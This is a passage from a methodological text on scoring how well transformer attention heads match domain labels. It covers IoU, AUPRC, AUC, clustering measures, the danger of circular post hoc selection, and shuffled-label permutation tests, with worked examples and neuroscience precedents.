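For the worked case, we assume that, apart from the marker, five tokens have a weight of 0.04 each, all of them medical. Seven more have 0.02 each, two of them medical, and another eighteen have 0.012 each, five of them medical. The medical tokens then receive 0.30 in total, as before. In the table, precision is the share of selected tokens that are medical, and recall is the share of medical tokens that are selected.

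| Tokens selected | Medical among them | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

IoU barely changes, although the first selection contains only medical words and misses most of them, while the last contains all of them and 18 other words. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without its $k$. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, set $k$ to the number of words that the annotators marked, for explanation methods other than attention. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it gives the method information from the annotations it is scored against. The term "IoU" can also cover different calculations. *ERASER* (2019), a widely used benchmark, compares stretches of text and counts a selected stretch as a match only if its IoU with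 a human-marked one exceeds 0.5, so an IoU of 0.41 would not count. It then computes F1 from the matches.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, avoids choosing $k$ by lowering the threshold step by step through all the weights:

$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

$P_i$ and $R_i$ are the precision and recall at step $i$. The three rows of the table are the first three steps, and the remaining words add nothing to the sum because recall has already reached 1. The sum is 5/12 × 1 + 2/12 × 7/12 + 5/12 × 12/30, or 0.68. A random order would give roughly 0.12, the share of tokens that are medical.

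AUPRC depends only on the order of the weights, so it can reverse a ranking that IoU produces. Muscato and colleagues report this for two versions of a classifier trained on English hate speech posts. The version trained on words that a majority of annotators had marked scored 0.141 on thresholded IoU and 0.745 on AUPRC. The version trained on every word that any annotator had marked scored 0.495 on IoU and 0.239 on AUPRC. The first version probably ordered the words well but had weights poorly suited to the fixed IoU cut-off. Reporting only one of these scores could therefore make either version look more plausible, depending on which score was chosen.

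### Documents: mean difference and area under the ROC curve

For document labels, the simplest case is a model like that of Liu and colleagues, with one weight per head in each document. Suppose that one head has these weights in eight documents:

| Label | Weights | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.31, 0.28, 0.24, 0.19 | 0.2550 |
| Legal | 0.22, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.1475 |

The mean difference is 0.1075. Whether that is large depends on the number of heads, because a document's head weights sum to 1. In a model with five heads, the average weight is 0.2, so the difference is about half the average. With the 180 heads that Liu and colleagues used for one of their collections, the average weight is 0.0056, and the same difference would be about 19 times the average.

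Because the head weights have a fixed sum, the mean differences across all heads must add up to zero. If one head gets 0.1075 more weight in medical documents than in legal ones, the others together get 0.1075 less, so at least one of them gets more weight in legal documents. Someone looking for a "law" head will therefore find a candidate even if no head responds to anything legal.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, compares the documents in pairs. It is the share of pairs of one medical and one legal document in which the medical one has the higher weight, with ties counting as half:

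$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,|J|}\sum_{i \in M}\sum_{j \in J}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]\right)$$

$M$ and $J$ are the sets of medical and legal documents, and $a_i$ is the head's weight in document $i$. Pairing each medical document with each legal one gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The medical documents at 0.31, 0.28 and 0.24 each have a higher weight than all four legal ones. The one at 0.19 is below the legal document at 0.22 and above the other three. The AUC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, where 0.5 would mean no tendency either way. Shuffling the labels would show how easily chance produces such a result with eight documents.

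Turning the weights into yes-or-no decisions discards information, and the result depends on the cut-off. If a head counts as firing when its weight is above 0.20, it agrees with the medical label in six of the eight documents. It agrees in seven with a cut-off of 0.23 and in five with 0.30. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) make a related objection to sharp thresholds in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output, and calculated the share of the contribution that fell inside a labelled region of an image. A hypothesis might require that share to be at least 80%. Two models can meet this requirement equally often even if one model's explanations cluster just where the hypothesis predicts and the other's scatter widely. Cinà and colleagues therefore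 add a measure of typical distance and use AUC to check whether the explanations separate the cases that fit the hypothesis from those that do not.

### Many heads and many labels

With dozens of heads and labels, researchers may want a single score for how well they match overall. A simple approach assigns each document to the head with the largest weight, then compares the resulting clusters with the labels. This ignores close calls, since a document with weights of 0.31 on one head and 0.30 on another is assigned entirely to the first.

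Purity gives each cluster its most common label and counts the documents that have it:

$$\mathrm{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |\omega_k \cap c_j|$$

$N$ is the number of documents, $\omega_k$ is the cluster of head $k$, and $c_j$ is the set of documents with label $j$. This score is also the accuracy of a many-to-one mapping, in which any number of heads may share a label. A one-to-one mapping assigns each label to at most one head. It uses the pairing with the most correct documents, and all other documents count as wrong.

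Mutual information needs no mapping. It measures how much knowing a document's head reduces the uncertainty about its label:

$$I = \sum_{k,j} p_{kj} \log_2 \frac{p_{kj}}{p_k\,p_j}$$

Here $p_{kj}$ is the share of documents with head $k$ and label $j$, and $p_k$ and $p_j$ are the overall shares of that head and that label. With equal numbers of medical and legal documents, the maximum of $I$ is 1 bit. The usual normalised version divides $I$ by the average of the label entropy and the cluster entropy, where entropy is the uncertainty about which group a document belongs to.

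The next table sorts four medical (M) and four legal (L) documents in three ways.

| Clusters | Purity | One-to-one accuracy | Mutual information (bits) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM, MLLLL | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| MMM, ML, LL, L | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| One document each | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the last row every document has its own cluster. Each cluster's most common label is therefore its only document's label, so all eight documents count as correct and purity is 8/8 = 1. Purity would also be 1 for any other collection split this way, even with random labels. Splitting a cluster can never lower purity, which matters for a model with 180 heads and 15 news categories, where an average of 12 heads can share each category. A one-to-one mapping instead penalises splitting. It would leave at least 165 heads unmatched and count their documents as errors,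 even if some of those heads divided medicine neatly into cardiology and paediatrics.

Mutual information also reaches its maximum in the last row. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, call this result "not merely wrong" but "maximally so", because one cluster per object reveals nothing about the labels. The usual normalisation lowers the score to 0.50, but Jerdee and colleagues object that it does so by making the score depend on the clusters as well as the labels. In their tests on artificial networks, the traditional measures were biased towards algorithms that found too many groups.

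One remedy, adjusted mutual information, subtracts the average score of random clusters of the same sizes. With one document per cluster, every random arrangement also scores 1 bit, so the adjusted score is 0. The correction also matters for ordinary clusters. If two heads each take four of the eight documents at random, mutual information averages about 0.11 bits and purity about 0.63. Jerdee and colleagues prefer reduced mutual information, which subtracts the information needed to describe how the clusters and labels overlap, and they normalise the result by the entropy of the true labels alone.

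Purity can also be high when there are too few clusters. On the restaurant sentences of Tulkens and van Cranenburgh, a model that assigned every sentence to the same head would reach a purity of about 0.60, the share labelled as food, but its mutual information with the labels would be zero.

### What the scores cannot see

Some scores barely change when a head is given the wrong label. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two checks on 18 scores that match single neurons with concepts. The first deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both checks. F1, IoU, AUPRC and correlation did so for more than 90% of neurons. But after the deletion, AUC as computed for the eight documents fell for only 53%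 of neurons, and the mean difference fell for only 60%. The paper did not cover attention heads, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

Most of the problems with these scores arise when labels are rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 documents are medical and that a head gives those documents its 20 highest weights. The AUC is then 1. Deleting ten of the labels lowers it only to about 0.9995, because the ten medical documents without labels are few compared with the 9,980 other documents. AUPRC would fall to a little under 0.6 on average. The attention ratio can also miss absent labels. If only six of the 12 medical tokens, chosen at random, are labelled, both shares halve on average and the ratio stays at 2.5. Correlation was the best score in a further test by Oikarinen and colleagues on neurons with known functions. It is 0.77 for the eight documents.

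Totals and averages can also hide a single extreme value. The 12 medical tokens would produce the same ratio if one of them, perhaps "hospital", had the whole 0.30 and the others had zero. If the medical documents had weights of 0.61, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.12, the mean difference would still be 0.1075, but one document would account for all of it, and the AUC would drop from 15/16 to 10/16.

None of the formulas can distinguish a domain from a confound, such as the newspaper that supplied many of the business articles in Shi and colleagues' data. They also leave out the classifier's output, so the IoU can be 1 even when the prediction does not depend on the labelled words.

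## Post hoc confirmation

Many of the match scores above changed with the choice of attention head, cut-off or treatment of special tokens. Post hoc confirmation occurs when researchers make these choices after seeing which options agree best with the domain labels, then present that agreement as evidence.

Suppose that a researcher calculates the AUC of 12 heads for medical against legal documents. Head 7 has the highest, 0.94, so the researcher names it the medical head and reports that its weights match the medical label with an AUC of 0.94. The number is correct. The mistake is to judge it as if someone had picked head 7 before seeing any labels. In symbols, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of readings that the researcher could have adopted, and let $S(r,y)$ be the match score of reading $r$ with the labels $y$. Then

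$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} S(r,y)\right] \;\geq\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\left[S(r,y)\right]$$

The left side is the average score of whichever reading scores highest. The right side is the highest average score that any single reading, fixed in advance, would get. If there is no real correspondence, every head has an expected AUC of 0.5, so the right side is 0.5. The left side is higher only because the researcher picks the reading after seeing the scores.

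### Confirmation bias, circular analysis and multiple comparisons

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and neglect the rest. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied how nearly 1,000 people responded to explanations of image classifiers. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to use only the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right only 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the first result confirmation bias, but it may be closer to trust in whatever a computer proposes, since few participants are likely to have had firm views about the species of bird in a photograph.

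A researcher without this habit can still commit post hoc confirmation. Using a script to pick the highest-scoring head inflates the winning score just as much, even if the researcher has no expectations about the result. Someone who badly wants to find a medical head can avoid the error by choosing the head and the scoring method before seeing any results.

Circular analysis means using the same data to select something and then to test it. In post hoc confirmation, researchers do this with an interpretation of attention weights. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also counts removing outliers as circular analysis when the criterion for removal is related to the outcome. For instance, a researcher might drop the medical articles on which head 7 has a low weight because they seem "not really medical". This would improve the match with the domain labels even though the head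 hasn't changed.

The multiple comparisons problem arises when researchers run many tests and some succeed by luck. Someone who reports all 12 heads and adjusts the significance threshold for 12 tests has dealt with it. But post hoc confirmation can happen with a single test. If a researcher browses heat maps of medical articles, notices disease names under head 7 and only then calculates a score, there is one test and nothing to adjust for. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

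### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a match of this kind runs as follows:

1. Many readings of the weights were available.
2. The domain labels guided the choice among them.
3. The same labels then scored the chosen reading.
4. So a good score was likely even if the weights and the labels had no real correspondence.

The number of available readings can be partly counted. In a study of BERT's last layer with word-level labels, the researcher could score each of the 12 heads by attention ratio, IoU, AUPRC or correlation, and could keep the special tokens, drop them, or drop both them and the punctuation. That makes 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 analyses, any of which would look reasonable in a published paper. Searching all 12 layers raises the number to 1,728, and also trying ten domain labels raises it to 17,280.

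If none of the 144 analyses reflected a real correspondence and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, an average of 7.2 would be positive. Dependence between the analyses does not change that average, but it does change the chance of at least one false positive. The 12 analyses of each head use the same weights, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would in effect be only 12 analyses. The effective number is probably between 12 and 144, and a researcher can measure the resulting error rate by repeating the whole search with shuffled labels.

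The count leaves out the least constrained choice, which is what to name each head. Liu and colleagues chose the names after reading each head's top words, and a list of 25 words will often fit several names.

Labels can guide the choice of attention head directly, when a script ranks heads by how well they match the labels, or indirectly, when someone chooses a head while browsing articles from the medical section. The second premise, that labels guided the choice, fails if the researcher picked the head on other grounds, such as its influence on the output. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gives the general rule that selection is legitimate if the selection criterion is statistically independent of the result when there is no real effect.

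They warn that criteria can look unrelated and still break this rule. For example, choosing the head with the highest overall weight can favor law over medicine, even though it seems neutral between them. Suppose the researcher has 90 medical documents and ten legal ones, and measures overall weight by averaging the two group means. The mean of the ten legal documents is noisier than the mean of the 90 medical ones. Among otherwise similar heads, the chosen one will therefore tend to have weights that happen to be high in the legal documents, which will make it look like a law head.

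The third premise fails if the researcher scores the chosen reading on new documents. Splitting the documents in half does not help if the researcher used both halves to choose the head.

Even when all three premises hold, the likelihood of a good score depends on the amount of data. With four medical and four legal documents and no real correspondence, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.22 around 0.5, so the best of 12 heads can easily exceed 0.8. With 2,500 documents of each kind, the standard deviation is about 0.008, and the best of BERT's 144 heads would rarely exceed 0.53. In a large collection, picking the best head therefore cannot turn noise into a strong match. Loose naming can still produce one, because a name invented to fit a list of words will fit it no matter how many documents the list came from.

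The argument concerns how much the match should change anyone's mind, and it doesn't show that the reading is false. Suppose a good match turns up 95% of the time when the correspondence is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. Finding one then multiplies the odds of a real correspondence by 19. If freedom of choice raises the 5% to 60%, the same finding multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

### Precedents from brain imaging

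Neuroscientists met these problems earlier, because a functional MRI scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels, and researchers often test each one for activity related to a task. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues first presented *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, for which they scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it which emotions the people were feeling. With a significance threshold of 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels, the analysis found an active region in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

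Even at a threshold of 0.001, an average of 130 of the 130,000 voxels in a typical scan would pass by chance. The salmon illustrates only this problem of multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues distinguish it from a second problem, which arises when a voxel is chosen for its high correlation. Noise has usually helped raise that correlation, so the estimate is inflated, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix it.

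Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured how large this second effect can be. In their main example, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. Only then did they split the data, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier used the pattern of activity to predict either the category of object the person was seeing or the judgement they were making, with chance at 50%. The researchers then repeated the whole analysis with random numbers in place of the scans.

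| What the classifier had to tell apart | Voxels selected with all the data | Voxels selected independently |
|---|---|---|
| Object categories, real scans | above 90% | about 75% |
| Judgements, real scans | above 90% | chance |
| Either one, random numbers | above 90% | chance |

Splitting the runs into odd and even gave no protection because the selection had already used both sets. Before the correction, a real effect, an absent effect and pure noise looked equally convincing. After it, only the real effect remained, and it was smaller.

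Circular selection also distorts results when the selected region contains a real effect. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues placed an active region in the data that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it by comparing A with D, then tested whether it responded more to A than to B. The test gave a false positive in 20 of 100 runs, where 5 would be expected by chance. An attention head that responds to medicine could mislead in the same way. If a researcher selects the head because it responds more to cardiology articles than to legal ones, it may also seem to respond more to cardiology than to paediatrics when it responds equally to both.

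Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or affected only a side result. The same caution is reasonable for attention studies.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon demonstration on a language model. It passes 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and correlates summaries of the internal vectors with the sentences' sentiment. Without correction, some correlations are significant at the 5% level, although the network has learned nothing. The paper treats this as the easy case because a standard correction should remove such results. It distinguishes these estimation errors from mismatches between the measurement and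 the claim, which no correction for the number of tests would fix. For example, researchers may show that a network's vectors contain information about a concept, then report that the network uses that information.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines a circular analysis as one that tests a model in a way that almost always accepts it, and then accepts it on that basis. He draws a related distinction between circularity that comes from noise and circularity that comes from existing knowledge, in which a new explanation passes because the comparison leaves out something already known. For example, if an attention head is known to give more weight to rare words, a test of the "medical" reading that ignores rarity will keep succeeding on new documents, because medical terms are rare there too.

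### "Fraud" and "debunk"

*Combining Similarity Features and Deep Representation Learning for Stance Detection* (Borges, Martins and Calado, 2018) presents a classifier that decides whether a news article agrees with a headline, disagrees with it, discusses it or is unrelated to it. The classifier uses attention in the style of Yang and colleagues, together with hand-made features. Borges and colleagues plot the attention weights on two words, "fraud" and "debunk", in headline-article pairs from the "agrees" and "disagrees" classes of the test set. The weights tend to be higher for "disagrees". Borges and colleagues write that this is "as expected" and confirms that attention provides interesting information for interpreting the model.

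Borges and colleagues give a direction that is plausible before seeing the weights, since an article that rejects a headline may well use words of refutation. The words come from a dictionary that the organisers of a public competition supplied, so nobody compiled the list by looking at the weights. Borges and colleagues describe the two words as frequent in the test data, which is a sensible reason for plotting them. Their conclusion is also modest, as they claim only that the weights can support interpretation and help people inspect results.

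The first premise of the argument applies, because the dictionary contains other words, including "deny" and "doubt", and the model has attention over sentences as well as words. The third premise applies too, because the stance labels define the comparison and were also the training target. It is unknown whether the labels guided the choice. Borges and colleagues do not report looking at other words, but they don't rule it out, and they write "as expected" without saying when they formed the expectation. The charge of post hoc confirmation is therefore unproven, but a reader cannot dismiss it, because the paper gives no results for the rest of the dictionary, no significance test and no effect size.

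Their heat maps show how easily such weights can be explained after the fact. In an example from the "agrees" class, the headline mentions a fake tweet, and "fake" has a high weight. They present this as sensible too, and it is, since the article confirms that the tweet was fake. But if high weights on words of refutation make sense in both classes, the opposite pattern might have been just as easy to explain.

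The network computes attention weights for the headline and the article separately, and only afterwards compares the two texts. An article therefore has the same raw weights whether it agrees or disagrees with its headline, so the weights on its words cannot reflect stance, which is the relation between the two texts. In the plot, these weights can differ between classes only because the classes contain different articles. The roughly 25,400 pairs in the test set use only 899 distinct articles, so a few articles with "debunk" in a prominent place could produce much of the difference.

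One of the hand-made features also records whether the headline contains words from the same refutation dictionary, so the classifier has this information even without attention. Removing all the hand-made features lowered the full model's score from 82.2% to 75.3%. Although the weights on the two words were higher in disagreeing pairs, the best version of the classifier recognised only about 13% of those pairs, so whatever the attention picked up seldom led to the right label.

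The plot is thus evidence that two words had higher weights in one class of this test set. It is weak evidence that attention in this model tracks refutation, and even weaker evidence that refutation explains the model's decisions. Plotting every word in the dictionary and counting each article once would have made the result much more informative with little extra work.

### Hypotheses that can fail

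Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and appealing pictures. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already believe, and advise readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. They recommend stating hypotheses that could turn out false, and show how to improve one in stages, using an example about neurons that respond selectively to a feature such as curves.

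The worst version of the hypothesis is that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how a network works, which is too vague for any result to contradict. A slightly better one predicts that selective neurons exist. This could turn out to be false, but it includes no estimate of how many would appear by chance. An average hypothesis predicts that removing the selective neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts that accuracy on inputs containing the feature will fall in proportion to how selective the removed neurons are. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, and the result that would favour it.

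Many claims about attention could be false in principle but are hard to refute in practice. For example, a search for a head that responds to law will find a candidate whether or not such a head exists. A stronger claim would specify the head, the score, the tokens to exclude and the result that would count as failure. It might be that head 7 will separate medical from legal articles with an AUC of at least 0.7, and that the AUC will stay above 0.65 when the two groups have the same length. The second prediction tests whether a difference in length explains the separation.

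However, precision alone does not prevent post hoc confirmation. A precise hypothesis can be falsifiable in general and still have no chance of failing on the data that suggested it.

### Semantic match

Cinà and colleagues offer a procedure for turning an impression of a model into such a hypothesis and measuring how well the explanations fit it. They call the fit semantic match. The procedure has four parts:

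1. **Condition.** State which cases the hypothesis covers, for example questions that the model answers correctly and whose answer is in the first sentence of a passage.
2. **Expected behaviour.** State what the explanation should look like in those cases, for example that the first sentence makes at least 30% of the total contribution to the answer.
3. **Coherence.** Take a reference case $c$ that satisfies both parts, define a distance $d$ between explanations, and calculate the median distance of all covered cases from it:

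$$\mathrm{MD} = \mathrm{median}_i \; d(e_i, e_c)$$

4. **Discrimination.** Use the same distances to predict which cases show the expected behaviour, and score the prediction by AUC.

Here $e_i$ is the explanation of case $i$. In the text experiment, the distance is the difference between the shares that two explanations give the first sentence, so shares of 50% and 5% are 0.45 apart. A low median means that most explanations resemble the reference. Cinà and colleagues repeat the calculation with different reference cases so that the result does not depend on a single case.

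The test of the procedure used two BERT models that answer questions about a passage. One was trained on passages with the answer always in the first sentence, and the other on a similar number of passages with the answers spread out. The first model should therefore rely on the first sentence even when the answer is elsewhere, so the correct verdict was known. The explanations came from SHAP, so the experiment is not evidence about attention weights.

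The procedure distinguished the biased model from the unbiased one. With a threshold of 50% for the first sentence, the median distance was small for the biased model and larger and more variable for the unbiased model. The first sentence usually contributed half or more in the biased model, compared with 10% to 20% in the unbiased one. When the answer was in the first sentence and the models identified it, both relied on that sentence to a similar degree, as they should.

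The same steps would work with attention, for example using the share of a head's weight that falls on medical terms as the explanation. The result would then depend on whether attention reflects what the model does, just as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on how faithful SHAP is to the model.

Cinà and colleagues present semantic match as a remedy for confirmation bias, and it does make unwelcome results easier to see. In an experiment on images, a classifier judged with 91.5% accuracy whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes, but the red shape contributed little to the classifier's answers. They then widened the hypothesis to include the largest and smallest shapes, which also determine the right answer. The three shapes together generally contributed less than half, and the team concluded that the model relied on spurious cues.

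The procedure does not prevent post hoc confirmation, because a researcher can still revise the hypothesis or the distance after seeing the scores. In an experiment with a small table of invented data, the median distance was initially 0.20. Cinà and colleagues traced this to a variable unrelated to the hypothesis, removed it from the distance and obtained 0.09. They had a good reason for the change and report both figures, but a less careful researcher could adjust the distance several times and report only the last result. In the text experiment, they plotted the results for every threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, which avoided the similar problem of choosing one threshold, such as 50%, and reporting only that result.

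### Readings made after the fact as hypotheses

Forbidding all post hoc interpretations would be too strict. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, explain that researchers who record brain activity choose time windows after looking at the data because experiments vary and a window fixed by precedent can miss a real effect. The problem is worse for attention heads. Training starts from random values, so head 7 in one trained classifier need not resemble head 7 in the next, and researchers often cannot tell which head to examine without looking at the heads first.

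Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends such readings as a source of hypotheses for later testing. His main example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreas tissue, then used attention and other methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The best model relied less than expected on insulin-producing cells, and the explanations highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distance between islets and fat cells directly and found that it was shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

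The measurement adds evidence because it is separate from the explanation that suggested it. However, Oh does not mention a second group of patients. If the hypothesis was tested on the same tissue samples that suggested it, the confirmation is partly circular.

Oh also replies to the worry about confirmation bias. He argues that human experts are prone to it too, and that the sensible response is to check their interpretations rather than do without them. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to abandon explanations altogether. It does not justify relying on a score that the researcher has already used to choose the interpretation, because that score would be inflated even if the researcher had no bias.

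The pancreas hypothesis also differs from most claims about attention because it was about a disease. The researchers could test it on tissue, whether or not the model had really used the distance to fat cells. The claim that head 7 tracks medicine is about the classifier itself, so a researcher has to settle on that interpretation first and then test it against the classifier's attention weights on documents that weren't used to choose it.

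## Shuffled labels

With only eight documents, a head can reach an AUC of 0.94 by chance. The shuffled-label test estimates how likely that is by scoring the same weights against random labels. If the weights have nothing to do with medicine or law, a fair share of random assignments should score as well as the real labels.

### The procedure

The test needs only the stored attention weights and the domain labels:

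1. Fix the match score and every choice behind it, such as the head, the tokens to leave out and any cut-off.
2. Compute the score with the real labels.
3. Reassign the labels among the documents at random. Leave the weights alone and keep the number of documents with each label the same.
4. Compute the score again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The shuffled scores approximate the null distribution, which contains the scores to expect if the weights and the labels had no connection.
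6. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, and convert the count into a p-value.

Shuffling the labels doesn't require rerunning the classifier, so thousands of shuffles usually take seconds. Comparing scores for the real and shuffled labels also shows which scores are high however the labels are assigned, such as a purity of 1 when every document has its own cluster.

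The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the real one if there is no connection. If $b$ of $B$ random shuffles score that high, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator. The real labelling is one of the possible assignments, so its score joins the $B$ shuffled scores, making $B + 1$ in total. The real score is also at least as high as itself, so it adds 1 to $b$, the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. If the labels are unrelated to the explanations, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$, so the chance that it comes in the top $b + 1$ places is $(b + 1)/(B + 1)$.

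The simpler fraction $b/B$ is an unbiased estimate of the share of assignments that score as high, but it produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, it gives a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the formula above. It can also be zero, which makes no sense because the real assignment always scores as high as itself. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. In a language model with 5,120 heads, about five heads would get a false zero with the same number of shuffles.

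The formula gives p-values that are slightly too high, because random shuffles can repeat one another or reproduce the real labelling. Phipson and Smyth give an example with ten observations in two groups of five, which allow 252 assignments. If none of 100 random shuffles scores as high as the real labels, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when every shuffle is a different assignment and none matches the real one.

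With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. Using too few shuffles makes a real match harder to detect but does not make false positives more likely.

### All 70 assignments of eight documents

With four medical and four legal documents, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. A computer can list them all, so random shuffles are unnecessary. The table gives the head's weights in order, with M for medical and L for legal.

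| Weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | M | M | M | L | M | L | L | L |
| Only assignment with a higher AUC | M | M | M | M | L | L | L | L |

The real labels have an AUC of 15/16, and the assignment in the last row has an AUC of 1. Every other assignment scores 14/16 or lower. Two of the 70 assignments, including the real one, therefore score at least 15/16, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The mean difference gives the same p-value, because the same two assignments have the largest differences.

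This is fairly good evidence of some connection, provided that the researcher chose the head and the score beforehand. It does not mean that the connection is 97% likely to be real, because the calculation assumes that there is none. A slightly smaller sample, with three documents of each kind, could not have produced a p-value this low. It allows only 20 assignments, so even a perfect AUC would have a p-value of 0.05.

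### The best of twelve heads

The p-value of 0.029 is wrong if the researcher scored 12 heads and picked this one because its AUC was the highest. If the heads are independent and none has any connection with the labels, the chance that at least one reaches 15/16 is

$$1 - \left(\frac{68}{70}\right)^{12} \approx 0.29$$

The researcher might also have been willing to call a head "law" if its weights were higher in the legal documents. An AUC of 1/16 or lower would then count as a success too, so four of the 70 assignments would qualify for each head instead of two. The chance of finding at least one "medical" or "law" head in noise would rise to $1 - (66/70)^{12}$, or about 51%.

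Real heads are not independent, because their weights in a document sum to 1 and several heads may respond to the same words. The maximum-score correction accounts for this. In each shuffle, the researcher scores every head against the same reassigned labels and keeps only the highest score. The researcher then compares the real highest score with these shuffled highest scores to get the p-value.

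The eight-document example shows why correlation between heads is not a problem. Suppose no head has tied weights. For each head, exactly two of the 70 label assignments then give an AUC of at least 15/16. If all 12 heads rank the documents in the same order, these two assignments are the same for every head, and the corrected p-value stays at 0.029. This is reasonable, because 12 copies of one head are no more likely than one to reach a high AUC by chance. If no two heads share any of these assignments, 24 of the 70 qualify and the p-value is 0.34. For unrelated rankings it would be around 0.29, as in the formula. The common Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, gives 0.34 in all these cases, so it is needlessly strict when heads rank documents similarly.

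*Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a paper on pooled brain-imaging data, credits the method to Westfall and Young. The method works because a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains. A threshold that the highest score rarely passes by chance therefore makes any false positive in the search unlikely.

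*Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* tested the shuffling correction on real brain data. Researchers repeatedly divided normal mice into two arbitrary groups and compared the groups' brain maps pixel by pixel, so every difference they found was a false positive. Their target rate was 5% of group comparisons with at least one false positive. With one standard correction, which relies on assumptions about the shape of the data, the rate reached 62%. A better-suited version could achieve 5%, but it was sensitive to its assumptions. Shuffling kept the rate under control in every case.

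The correction works even for very large searches. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) searched about 32,000 features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from a language model's internal vectors. They compared answers that used philosophical vocabulary with recipes and car-repair instructions. The largest difference in any feature's average activation was 31.55. In 200 random regroupings of the texts, the largest difference averaged 1.43. The feature with the largest difference can change from one regrouping to the next without invalidating the comparison, which is between two searches rather than two measurements of one feature.

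### Repeating every choice

Researchers often try several scores or cut-offs as well as several heads, and each shuffle then has to include all of those choices. Scores on different scales can't be compared directly, because an attention ratio of 4 would always exceed an AUC of 0.94. One solution is to convert every score to its own p-value and record the smallest p-value in each shuffle, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes for brain scans.

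*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much the choice of score and cut-off can affect a p-value. Among the 192 attention heads it examines in the language model Gemma 4 31B, four heads whose removal did the most damage on certain tasks ranked 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st on a score for copying text. The chance that four random heads would all rank in the top 38 is 0.0013. But the analysis could have used either of two other scores, or a cut-off of 30 or 50. When each of 10,000 shuffles was scored with whichever combination gave it the best result, the p-value rose to 0.0133.

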